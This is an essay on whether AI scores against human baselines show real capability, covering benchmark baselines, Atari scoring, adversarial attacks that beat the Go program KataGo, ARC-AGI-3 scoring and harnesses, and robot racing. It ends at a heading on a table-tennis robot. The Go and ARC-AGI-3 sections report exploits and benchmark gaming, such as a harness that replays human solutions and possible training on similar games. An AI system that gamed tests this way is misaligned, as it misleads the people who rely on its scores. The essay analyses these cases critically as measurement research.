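# Whether Comparisons with Human Performance Show What AI Systems Can Do

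## What "human level" means and what a comparison is supposed to show

Developers, researchers and journalists often describe artificial intelligence (AI) systems by comparing them with people. The practice dates from the field's beginnings, when Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with an imitation game. IBM later matched its chess computer Deep Blue against Garry Kasparov, and its question-answering system Watson against the *Jeopardy!* champions Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter. In most comparisons today, a research team creates a benchmark (a set of tasks with a scoring rule), has some people attempt the tasks, and reports their score next to the scores of AI systems.

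The *human baseline* is the score that a stated group of people gets on a task under stated conditions. A system that scores above the baseline is *superhuman* on that task, but not necessarily on others. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that machine-learning researchers typically treat a problem as solved once the best system, working alone, scores above the baseline.

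*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) mentions sensible reasons for comparing AI systems with people: automation (an employer wants to know whether a machine can do a job that people now do), risk and policy, and intuition. Most readers can't interpret a score of 85% on a set of graduate science questions until they learn that experts in the subject average about 70%. But Romero and colleagues also complain that these comparisons often use whoever was easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or crowd workers, and that claims of "human level" change with the sample and the benchmark.

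### Four choices behind a human baseline

"Human level" is undefined until someone specifies which people, under what conditions, on what score, and at what cost. Similarly, Aguilera Briones (2026) notes in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that calling a system better than the average human at cognitive tasks leaves open which humans, which tasks, and what access and effort each side gets.

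Suppose that on a test of finding faults in electrical networks, novices score 40%, specialists 70%, the best individual 90%, and a team of specialists 98%. An AI system that scores 80% is superhuman compared with novices or specialists but below human level compared with the best individual, and it makes ten times as many errors as the team. Two reports could therefore describe the system as above and below human level, and both could be correct. The baselines can also change. If the specialists were given a second day and their score rose to 85%, the system would fall below them without having changed. For a company that wants to replace somebody, the relevant baseline is the score of whoever does the work now.

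In 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI ran a competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to get a human baseline for FrontierMath, its benchmark of hard mathematics problems. *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that about forty strong undergraduates and subject experts formed eight teams, which had four and a half hours and internet access for 23 problems. The average team solved 19% of them, and OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22%. But 35% of the problems were solved by at least one team, so o4-mini scored well below the teams' combined result. Epoch AI considered 19% a little low as a human baseline, because no team had an expert in every field, and 35% too high, because it counts eight human attempts against one by o4-mini.

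Epoch AI then tried to adjust for the harder mix of problems in the competition. This raised the human figures to about 30% and 52%, but the same adjustment predicted 37% for o4-mini, which had scored 19% on the full benchmark. Epoch AI doubted the adjustment, and that doubt seems right. Later systems have exceeded all of these scores.

Researchers differ widely on which people to test. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind propose testing a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, to place a system on the whole range of human ability. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in choosing experiments, recruited 24 researchers with direct experience of the problems, had at least two attempt each task, and took the best attempt as the baseline. A system could beat nearly everyone in a general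 sample of adults and still lose to every specialist, because such a sample contains very few specialists.

Conditions include time, tools, practice and pay. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) re-examined the human baselines of SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks. The best systems had outscored people on six of them. Crowd workers on one reading task earned an average of $3.60 an hour, while workers on six other tasks earned $23.75. Declerck and colleagues suggest that low pay may explain some of the gap on the reading task by reducing workers' motivation. On almost every task, people also answered only part of the test, as little as 3% in one case, while the systems answered all of it.

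The tools human participants use have become hard to control, because people now do much of their work with AI. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can build AI agents, let its human participants use a coding assistant running Claude Opus 4.8 and compared them with an agent running the same model, so its human baseline is a person plus the system under test. *TasteVal* also gave its experts an Opus 4.8 coder, the same one the tested systems had, but barred them from using AI to design experiments or interpret results, the parts of the work that depend on judgement. It paid them to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. Neither arrangement is wrong, but readers cannot tell from the term "human baseline" alone which one was used.

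The choice of score can decide the result of a comparison. In SuperGLUE, "human performance" is an average of individual scores for one task and a majority vote among several people for most of the others. Ranks can also mislead. *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026) gives three AI systems overall scores of 0.415, 0.391 and 0.325 in a data-science competition with 29 teams, yet each would have come 11th. *ALE-Bench* (2025), a benchmark built from programming contests, reports a rating that puts OpenAI's o4-mini-high in the top 11.8% of people, but argues that this rating probably overstates the system's skill because its results are spread differently from those of people with similar ratings.

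*Human-Level AI* (2014), a reference page from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, distinguishes two meanings of "human level" that people confuse and that differ in cost. AI is human-level *at any cost* if it reproduces what a person does, at whatever price and speed. It is human-level *at human cost* if it is also as cheap as a person and usable in the same situations. A system that did one worker's job for ten billion dollars a year would be human-level only in the first sense.

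AI Impacts says the two meanings matter for different questions. Human level at any cost matters for how people will react to such a machine, and for whether it would acquire resources illicitly and cause destruction. Human level at the cost of a human worker matters for the labour market, very fast economic growth, and AI development that speeds itself up. The delay between reaching the first and the second is hard to estimate, even if hardware keeps getting cheaper, because an early system might be both very expensive and much slower than a person.

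A definition of human-level AI has to specify the quality of the work as well as its cost. AI Impacts asks what to say if machines replaced every hairdresser and gave slightly worse haircuts for far less money. If that doesn't count as human-level, machines could replace everybody before human-level AI arrives, and if it does, the definition has to say how much worse the haircut may be. The surveys of AI researchers in 2016 and 2022 used a stricter definition, under which unaided machines do every task both better and more cheaply than human workers. A machine at least as good as a person at every skill would be far better at many of them, so the first "human-level" system in this sense would already look superhuman.

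### Whether to drop the term

The forum post *Taboo "human-level intelligence"* argues that people should stop using the phrase. It points out that human intelligence varies widely and has many dimensions, that a pocket calculator already calculates better than anyone, and that an AI system could be dangerous without being able to compose great music. According to the post, the phrase's vagueness also makes it easy to dismiss a system because it can't do some small thing that people can, or because it doesn't match the best expert, a standard by which no human has human-level intelligence. The phrase may also lead readers to suppose that the danger begins with consciousness.

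One commenter took "human level" to mean the level of the median person. The post's author replied that nothing special happens to the level of risk when a machine becomes smarter than half of humanity, compared with when it reaches an IQ of 95 or 126. Another commenter took the phrase to mean anywhere from the 10th to the 100th percentile on the tasks under discussion. This commenter defended it as useful for describing hypothetical systems that are neither obviously below nor obviously above people in broad capabilities, but granted that such systems may never exist.

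The argument about thresholds is correct, but it is weaker as a case against all comparison with people, because it applies only when the speaker hasn't said which people. "Above the median of forty radiologists who had ten minutes per scan" is a human comparison, and there is no need to ban it. A more radical option is to leave people out of the description and treat a system as an optimisation process that reliably pushes outcomes towards those that rank high on some criterion.

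### How many benchmarks report a human baseline

Most benchmark papers have no human baseline. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) started from 46,114 articles in the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They kept the 2,189 whose title or abstract contained "benchmark" and either "LLM" (large language model) or "language model". A language model narrowed these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers then checked those by hand and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

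The reviewers recorded whether each paper presents a human baseline on its task. The codebook lists 146 that did and 305 that did not. That makes 451, six more than the number of papers, and the main text's figure of 32.4% is 146 out of 451. The mismatch hardly matters, since the share is about a third either way. The sampling is a more serious limit because it excludes benchmarks that companies release without peer review, including some of the ones the public hears most about.

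A benchmark doesn't always need a human baseline. *BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for grading benchmarks, exempts tasks that people cannot complete, and otherwise gives full marks only to benchmarks that state human performance and explain how they obtained it. Leaving out the baseline is harder to excuse when an evaluation claims to measure human-like performance, but *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) found a surprising number of such evaluations with no human data. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, and any differences between their test and the AI system's.

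### Performance, capability and construct validity

A careful human baseline does not settle what the system's own score means. *Performance* is the score a system obtains on one occasion, while *capability* is what the system could do across a range of conditions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) makes nearly the same distinction, using "competence" for having a capability and "performance" for successfully showing it.

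A single test run can understate what a system is able to do. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports two runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro from 2025 on the same 48 problems, one through the ordinary web app and one through Epoch AI's own testing software. Each run solved six problems (13%), but together they solved eight (17%), so each run missed two problems that the system solved in the other.

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability that its makers say it measures. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school arithmetic word problems, to be generally valid for grade-school mathematics. They are less comfortable with using a good score to make claims about logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension and calculation. Their other example is a competition that forbids calculators, so the examiners pick numbers that keep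 the arithmetic easy. A score on those problems would not predict how well a language model handles large numbers, which such models struggle with.

Inferring a person's ability from an exam score is often harmless, because examiners know roughly which skills go together in people. Making the same inference about machines assumes what psychologists call measurement invariance, which means that test-takers of equal ability have the same distribution of scores whichever group they belong to. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) argues that AI models don't behave during tests the way theories built for people assume, partly because small changes to the input that shouldn't matter can alter their answers.

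### Three inferences from one result

People use a comparison with a human baseline to support three claims: that the system would do as well on the same task under other conditions, that it would do well on other tasks, and that using it would have some effect in the world.

An AI system that beats people at a task under one set of conditions may not beat them under another. In *ALE-Bench*, AI systems typically perform better in short programming contests than in long ones. A language model can write and test many programs in the time a person needs to explore a few approaches. In a long contest, people come up with more sophisticated solutions, and producing many programs helps less against those. Winning a short contest is therefore poor evidence of how a system would do in a long one, even though both are called "competitive programming".

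With other tasks, the difficulty is an old problem in the philosophy of induction, which Reynolds (2026) borrows from Nelson Goodman in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*. Every emerald examined so far is green. Every one is also "grue", meaning green if first examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. The observations fit both descriptions, but the descriptions imply different colors for emeralds first examined after that date. In the same way, a high score on a set of legal questions fits both "good at legal reasoning" and "good at legal questions only when the relevant text is supplied". The difference matters when a lawyer asks for a memo that depends on finding current law. More questions of the same type won't show which description is right.

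An AI system's effects in the world also depend on people. Kulveit and colleagues cite earlier work in which making a system more accurate on its own could make the human-machine team perform worse, because people could no longer predict when the system would be wrong. They would keep tests of systems working alone as a low-effort screen and add tests of people working with them. Randomised trials come closer to measuring effects, but *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes their limits. A sound trial supports the claim that AI assistance caused an average change of a certain size among its participants, but does not by itself support the same claim about other people, tasks, organisations or versions of the system.

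It is tempting to collect one good study for each step and treat the set as a proof. Reynolds argues that this fails, and states the point compactly:

$$\mathrm{Warr}(C_1) \wedge \mathrm{Warr}(C_2) \not\Rightarrow \mathrm{Warr}(C_2 \circ C_1)$$

Here $C_1$ might be the inference from a benchmark score to performance on new questions, and $C_2$ the inference from the quality of a law firm's drafts to the firm's savings. Good evidence for both doesn't justify inferring the savings from the score, because the drafts may come from a different product, deal with different cases, and include a lawyer's corrections.

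*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) builds a price index for AI services on a scale of AI capability. It audited that scale step by step, and the verdict changed at almost every step. The scale failed on whether scores reflect the capability they are supposed to measure, but passed on whether it tracks capability outside the tests. Part of the evidence for the pass was that estimated capability rose with release date across 757 models, though any quantity that rises over time would also pass this test.

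Skipping a step has practical consequences. Vendors of legal research tools advertised their products as free of hallucinations (invented facts or citations) based on how they had built them. Reynolds notes that researchers later ran a preregistered evaluation of such tools and found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

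## Contests in games

In May 1997, Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the world chess champion, by 3½ points to 2½. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the board game Go, by four games to one. According to Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*, the chess result shocked the world, and some people had thought the Go result impossible. Observers took each win as a step towards human-like intelligence. *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game*, an article from New York University's engineering school, disputes that reading.

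As with exams, skill at a game is evidence of broader ability in people but not in machines. Anyone who plays chess as well as Kasparov can also learn a new card game in an evening, whereas Deep Blue could only play chess. DeepMind later built on AlphaGo's design to make AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, and other learning programs went on to master the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II. But *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), ranks AlphaZero as less general than "general game playing" programs, which can play any game once given its rules. Those programs work out their inputs and outputs from the rules, while people have to design AlphaZero's by hand.

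### Atari and the human-normalised score

One way to test for generality is to have the same algorithm learn many games. Researchers have done this since the 2010s with the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of more than 60 Atari games. DeepMind's DQN was one of the first algorithms to play many of them reasonably well from the screen image alone, with the same settings throughout. A thousand points may be a triumph in one game and a poor start in another, so researchers usually convert raw scores to a *human-normalised score*:

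$$\text{human-normalised score} = 100\% \times \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

Scores are scaled so that random play gets 0% and the reference human gets 100%. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, random play scores about 1.7 points and the reference human 30.5. An agent that scores 400 beats random play by 398.3 points, while the human beats it by 28.8, so the agent gets 398.3 / 28.8, or about 1,383%.

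The figure is so large mainly because the reference human did badly, so it does not mean the agent is fourteen times as good as a person. If the reference human had practised until they scored 200, the same agent would get about 201%.

Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, compared the reference human's scores with the human world records for 58 Atari games. Under the usual formula, which counts the reference human's score as 100%, the median record was about 4,400% and the mean about 99,300%. Rainbow, the leading agent at the time, had a median of about 200%.

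They then replaced the reference human, whom they call a beginner, with the record holder. Random play still scores 0% on the new scale, so an agent's new score in a game is its old score divided by the record's old score. An agent that scored 200% on the old scale, in a game where the record was 4,400%, gets about 4.5% on the new one. Rainbow had a median score of 4.20% across the games and beat the record in two of them.

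Even those figures depended on generous conditions. The Atari emulator always responds to the same moves in the same way, so an agent can do well by memorising a sequence. Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow under stricter rules that other researchers had proposed. Under these rules, the emulator repeats some of the agent's actions at random, the agent gets no signal when it loses a life during training, and it can choose from all 18 joystick actions instead of only the useful ones. Rainbow's median fell by 1.59 points to 2.61%, and it beat the record in only one game. The drop is nearly as large as the 1.8-point gap between DQN and Rainbow when both train in the same way.

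The time limit also affects scores. In easy games such as Atlantis, the agent never dies, so its score grows with the time allowed. Under the stricter rules, Rainbow beat no human records with a five-minute limit, one with a thirty-minute limit, and three with no limit. People had set those records over several hours.

The early claims of superhuman play were true relative to the baseline that researchers used, but they did not show that the agents were better than the best players. A world record is also a strange baseline, because it is the best result anyone has registered, from an unknown number of attempts, while Toromanoff and colleagues score an agent by its average over 100 consecutive games. This comparison favours people, as does the pooled score of the eight FrontierMath teams, so I would not treat 4.20% as Rainbow's true level. The more useful finding is that the scores of the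 beginner and the record holder on the same game typically differ by a factor of about 44.

Later agents have done much better. *Agent57* (Badia et al., DeepMind, 2020) reports that its agent beat the usual human baseline in all 57 games of the standard set. *Learnable Behavior Control* (Fan et al., 2023) reports that its agent beat the world record in 24 of them.

Much recent work measures how well an agent can learn from a small amount of play. In the Atari100K benchmark, an agent gets 100,000 steps in each of 26 games. Many agents built for it learn a *world model*, which predicts the next screen from the previous ones and the agent's action, and then practise inside this simulation of the game. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, tested whether agents that play well have good world models. They trained five such agents on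 Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21, froze each agent's world model, and trained a new player from scratch inside it. Simulus scored 20.8 in the real game, but the player trained inside its model scored −11.6. For STORM, the scores were 18.7 and −21.0, the worst possible result. In the frozen models, the ball sometimes vanished or reversed direction for no reason.

Lu and colleagues ran the same test on all 26 games with four of the agents, and the new players did worse in 22 to 26 games, depending on the agent. They suggest that a world model may only need to be accurate around the situations its agent currently encounters, because the agent keeps correcting it with experience from the real game. Their check of this idea gave mixed results, and they trained each agent only once. Still, a nearly perfect score at Pong is weak evidence that an agent has learned how Pong works.

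### How to beat a superhuman Go program

Go is a harder test of what a win over human champions means, because the best programs beat professionals by a wide margin. KataGo was the strongest publicly available program when Wang, Gleave and colleagues set out to beat it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a search through possible continuations. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 *visits* per move, a measure of how much it searches.

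Go programs normally learn by playing against themselves. Wang and colleagues instead trained an opponent, called an adversary, against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, so that it would learn to beat KataGo and not to imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run the network on any position but had no access to the network's weights. Because it would have learned little from losing every game, it first faced early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

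The first adversary won by exploiting the scoring rules. It secured one corner of the board, left a few stones scattered in KataGo's territory, and got KataGo to pass too early. The adversary then passed as well, which ended the game. Under the computer rules that KataGo had trained on, KataGo got no points for territory with enemy stones still in it. This worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

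A Go player could fairly call it a technicality when an adversary wins because KataGo passes too early. Wang and colleagues therefore barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games. They next trained a new adversary against the patched program, using about 14% as much compute as was used to train KataGo.

The new adversary exploits a real weakness. It lets KataGo build a large group of stones in a ring, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against ordinary KataGo at 4,096 visits. More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, a setting at which KataGo needs over an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

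The adversary plays Go badly enough that amateurs beat it, but without further training it won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs.

People can use the trick much more effectively. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and co-author of the paper, learned it by studying the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Other players have since repeated the attack against several programs, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo.

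### Three attempts to fix the weakness

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the trick was under way. That stopped the existing adversary, which won none of 50 games against a later version of KataGo, even when KataGo was limited to 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, and it won 47% of games with KataGo using 4,096 visits.

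Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether more thorough defences would hold. They studied KataGo's continued training on hand-made positions, repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a different kind of neural network. The table gives the main results against newly trained adversaries.

| Defended program | Adversary's method | Program's visits per move | Adversary's wins |
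|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | The same separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
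| New program with a vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

Training on hand-made positions taught KataGo to handle the rings it had seen, but not larger or differently shaped ones. The December 2023 version also had a weakness unrelated to rings. The adversary could get it to give away two stones for no benefit, in a position where the rule against repeating the board stopped it from recapturing. KataGo had trained with that rule, and its network's input marked the moves the rule forbids.

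In the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an adversary to beat KataGo and training KataGo to beat the adversary. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries but still often lost to the last one. It also lost to a separate adversary, trained outside these rounds with less than 5% of the compute used to train the defended program. The variations that beat it were mostly small changes to the stones inside the ring, which make little difference to a human defender. The defence did help, since the separate adversary almost stopped winning once KataGo searched more. Finding new attacks was the bottleneck, taking 18 times as much compute as training the defences.

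The third defence tested a theory about the cause. KataGo and similar programs use convolutional networks, which build up a representation of the board from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn to judge whether a group is safe by a local rule that fails for large groups. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. By their estimate it played at the level of the best humans with 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. It was still vulnerable to the ring attack, and at 512 visits it lost 2.5% of its games even to the original adversary, which had never trained against it. This makes convolutional networks an unlikely cause. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play, since a program that only plays copies of itself may never face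 an opponent that uses the attack.

### Is KataGo still superhuman?

A 2023 forum post was titled "There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs". I think this goes too far. KataGo is superhuman in normal games, where it would still beat any professional, but not against everyone who has studied its weaknesses, since Pelrine beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of their games.

The adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, but amateurs beat the adversary. The experiments therefore refute the idea that Go skill is a single quantity that KataGo has more of than people do. If it were, a player who beats KataGo should also beat everyone KataGo beats. A rating based on games against ordinary opponents does not reveal this pattern of wins.

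Wang and colleagues describe the result as a gap between average-case and worst-case performance. That is accurate, but "worst case" can make the failure sound rare, when an opponent who knows the trick can use it in every game. Someone who wants KataGo to comment on an ordinary game can mostly ignore this weakness, but it is a risk for anyone who bets money on KataGo against strangers.

Human champions have weaknesses too, but one reason to judge a program's weaknesses more strictly is that human players learn during a match. A professional who lost a large ring of stones would watch for that danger in the next game, while the program that Wang and colleagues tested does not change between games. Tseng and colleagues also use a less demanding standard than having no weaknesses. A program meets this standard, which they call human robustness, if nobody can get it to make a losing blunder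 that a person would avoid. None of their defended programs met it.

It is less clear how far the result extends beyond Go. Wang and colleagues grant that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be one of the easier places to make a system robust, because the rules allow an attacker few options, the programs are far stronger than people on average, and they are trained to beat hostile opponents. I find the second argument more persuasive, but settling the question will require tests in other fields.

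### Learning a game from scratch

All these programs had practised their game extensively before they played a human opponent. Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, and his colleagues argued in 2026 that this makes winning a misleading sign of general intelligence. People can pick up an unfamiliar game, which AI systems mostly can't do. Togelius and his colleagues write that when a language model is given a new game, "the result is almost certain failure".

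Their case covers each of the main methods. Reinforcement learning produces agents that are expert only in the situations they trained on, and changing the colours or positions on the screen can make them fail. Programs that plan ahead, like those for chess and Go, carry over to other games more easily, but they need a fast and accurate simulation, which most modern video games don't provide. Language models train mainly on text and have little experience of acting in a game and seeing what happens. When they do succeed at well-known games, they often rely on software that people wrote for that game to read the screen, manage memory and carry out moves. In NYU Tandon's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*, Togelius, who adapted a seven-year-old game benchmark for language models, says "They absolutely suck. All of them," although the same models can write a playable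 game from a single request.

Popular Science's comparison of playing times supports the argument less than it appears to. The magazine reports that a curiosity-driven agent may need four million key presses, or about 37 hours of continuous play, to finish a game, while an average person works out entirely new mechanics in under ten hours. But finishing a game is different from working out its mechanics, and 37 hours is not very far from ten. The millions or billions of simulated games that NYU Tandon mentions for other reinforcement learning systems are stronger evidence.

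Togelius and colleagues propose a test in which a system would have to play and win any of the top 100 games on Steam or the iOS App Store, without earlier training on them, in about the time a person needs. *AI GameStore* (2026) tries something similar on a smaller scale, comparing systems with typical human players who get the same amount of play. It tested seven leading models on 100 games, and the best scored below 10% of the human average on most of them. Google DeepMind (2026) credits its agent SIMA 2, which sees the screen and uses an ordinary keyboard and mouse, with "human-like play" in commercial 3D games such as No Man's Sky. That phrase is the developer's own description, not a score against a human baseline.

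### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a new game

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that builds tests of general intelligence, measures learning speed with its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels that build on one another, and the designers avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reactions give no advantage, unlike in robot sports.

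The benchmark has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for a competition. The private games are harder than the public ones, and the foundation deliberately made them different because it suspects that models had trained on material very similar to its earlier puzzles. Google's Gemini 3, for example, correctly matched numbers to the puzzles' colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colours.

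A system's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. For a completed level $\ell$, let $h_\ell$ be the human action count and $a_\ell$ the system's. The level score is

$$S_\ell = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_\ell}{a_\ell}\right)^2\right)$$

and a level that the system doesn't finish scores zero. If people need 10 actions and the system needs 20, it gets 25%. If it needs 50, it gets 4%. The formula here follows *VISTA* (2026), which used the foundation's official scoring program. The equation in *ARC-AGI-3* squares the cap as well, which would allow 132% on a level, but its text gives the maximum as 115%.

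Later levels count for more. In a game with $n$ levels of which the system completes the first $k$, the score is

$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{n} \ell},\ \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{n} \ell\, S_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{n} \ell}\right)$$

The first term stops a system from making up for unfinished levels by playing the early ones very efficiently. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

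The benchmark counts only actions in the game, so a system can reason for any length of time between moves. The foundation puts the cost of testing one leading model on the full set at tens of thousands of dollars. AI Impacts distinguishes reaching human level at any cost from reaching it at human cost, and the benchmark tests only for the first.

To set the human baseline, the foundation recruited 486 members of the public in San Francisco, paid them $115 to $140 a session plus $5 for each game they solved, and had ten people try each game for about 20 minutes. It says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten finished every level of each game. The action count $h_\ell$ comes from the middle of the group that completed the level and excludes those who got stuck, so a typical participant would score below 100%. Someone who matched the baseline on the first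 four levels of a five-level game and gave up on the last would get 67%.

### What the scores measure

When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the leading models failed almost completely. In the rescored results from April, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 0.50%, ahead of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 0.40%. The foundation stopped each attempt at a level after five times the human action count, so any completed level scored at least 4%. Opus 4.6 therefore completed at most about an eighth of the levels, with later levels weighted more heavily.

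Scores rose quickly after that. In July, the ARC Prize Foundation reported 30.16% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. In September, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it reported that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. A *harness* is the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and the foundation uses that score to compare them. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, which is the material the model can take into account at once.

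The harness made a difference of 37 points, more than Opus 5's score in July. Context management probably matters so much because each screen has 4,096 cells, and a plain record of past screens soon fills the available space. A model that loses track of what it tried earlier has to try it again, and repeated actions lower the score heavily. If a system completed every level at the same efficiency, a score of 62.7% would mean it used about 26% more actions than the human baseline.

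The Standard score is better for comparing models, because they all get the same software. The Provider Adapter score is better for judging what Astra can do as part of a complete system, and it is arguably the fairer comparison with people, who bring their own memory to the game. Both scores depend on the software as well as the model. OpenAI says that Astra "saturates" the benchmark, which is true only with the Provider Adapter. The foundation says that it isn't claiming Astra is artificial general intelligence.

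A harness can also contain human knowledge of the games, which would defeat the purpose of the test. The foundation showed this with software that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human solutions. Subtler help can also have large effects. Researchers at Duke University built a harness while looking at three of the public games. On a version of another public game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without the harness and 97.1% with it, but on a version of yet another, it scored 0.0% both times. The foundation concluded that hand-built harnesses don't carry over to unfamiliar games, and for its official scores in March it gave models only a short prompt and no tools. It also predicted that companies would build the best general ideas into their own products. Context management seems to be one of these ideas, and a score of 99.9% is hard to explain by help that suits only a few games.

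Training could also account for some of the rise since March. A developer could generate huge numbers of similar games and train a model on them, which the foundation considers a form of overfitting that it wants to discount. There is no public evidence that OpenAI did this, but the scores alone don't show whether a model has become better at learning new games or has practised on many games of this type.

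Researchers also disagree about what makes the games hard for AI. The foundation took the Duke result as evidence that reading the grid isn't the obstacle, since the same model succeeded with the right strategy. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) claims the opposite in its subtitle, "Perception, Not Planning, Governs ARC-AGI-3". Some newer work is hard to compare with the official scores. *Schema* (2026), for instance, tests its method on the 25 public games, which are easier and excluded from the foundation's official leaderboard.

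Given Astra's results, Togelius and colleagues' phrase "almost certain failure" no longer describes how the best language models do on unfamiliar games, at least when the games are small, turn-based and solvable by people in about 20 minutes. But the test they proposed is much harder. Many popular commercial games run in real time, take tens of hours and have no clear measure of success, and a high score on ARC-AGI-3 is weak evidence of how a system would handle them.

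## Contests in the physical world

When AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, a person placed its stones on the board. A robot in a sports contest has to carry out its own movements, so its result depends on its body and sensors as well as its control software. Robots have recently beaten human champions or records in running, table tennis and drone racing. In all three, it takes some work to tell how much of the result came from the software.

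### The Beijing half-marathon

On 19 April 2026, a humanoid robot called Lightning ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. Jacob Kiplimo of Uganda had set the human record of 57 minutes and 20 seconds in Lisbon the month before. According to the Associated Press article *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026), the robot that won the previous year took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds. Lightning's maker, the smartphone company Honor, gave it a liquid-cooling system and legs about 95 cm long, modelled on those of outstanding athletes.

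More than 100 robots ran in a lane parallel to the human runners' lane. About 40% navigated by themselves, and people steered the others by remote control. A remote-controlled robot, also from Honor, crossed the line first in 48 minutes and 19 seconds, but Lightning won the title because the scoring rules favoured autonomous robots. Smithsonian magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026) reports that Lightning crashed into a barricade and fell in the last stretch, and that people helped it back up.

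Only 6 of the 21 robots finished the Beijing half-marathon in 2025. Neither the Associated Press nor Smithsonian magazine gives a finishing rate for 2026, though CBS News' *Humanoid robot beats human half-marathon world record in Beijing* (2026) mentions a robot that broke to pieces in a fall and was carried off on a stretcher. The 2026 record is the best result from a field of over a hundred, so it doesn't show how reliably such robots run.

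The remote-controlled robot beat the human record by nine minutes with a person steering, so autonomous navigation can't be what makes these robots fast. Software presumably kept both robots upright, and balancing on two legs at 25 km/h is a hard control problem. But much of the speed came from the motors, legs and cooling. Alan Fern, a roboticist at Oregon State University, thinks the race reflects the state of Chinese hardware manufacturing more than any significant scientific advance.

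Nobody takes a motorcycle's speed as a sign of intelligence, and a robot with strong motors has some of the same advantage over a runner. Losses are ambiguous too, because a robot that overheats after five kilometres will lose to a casual jogger however good its software is.

### Ace, the table-tennis robot

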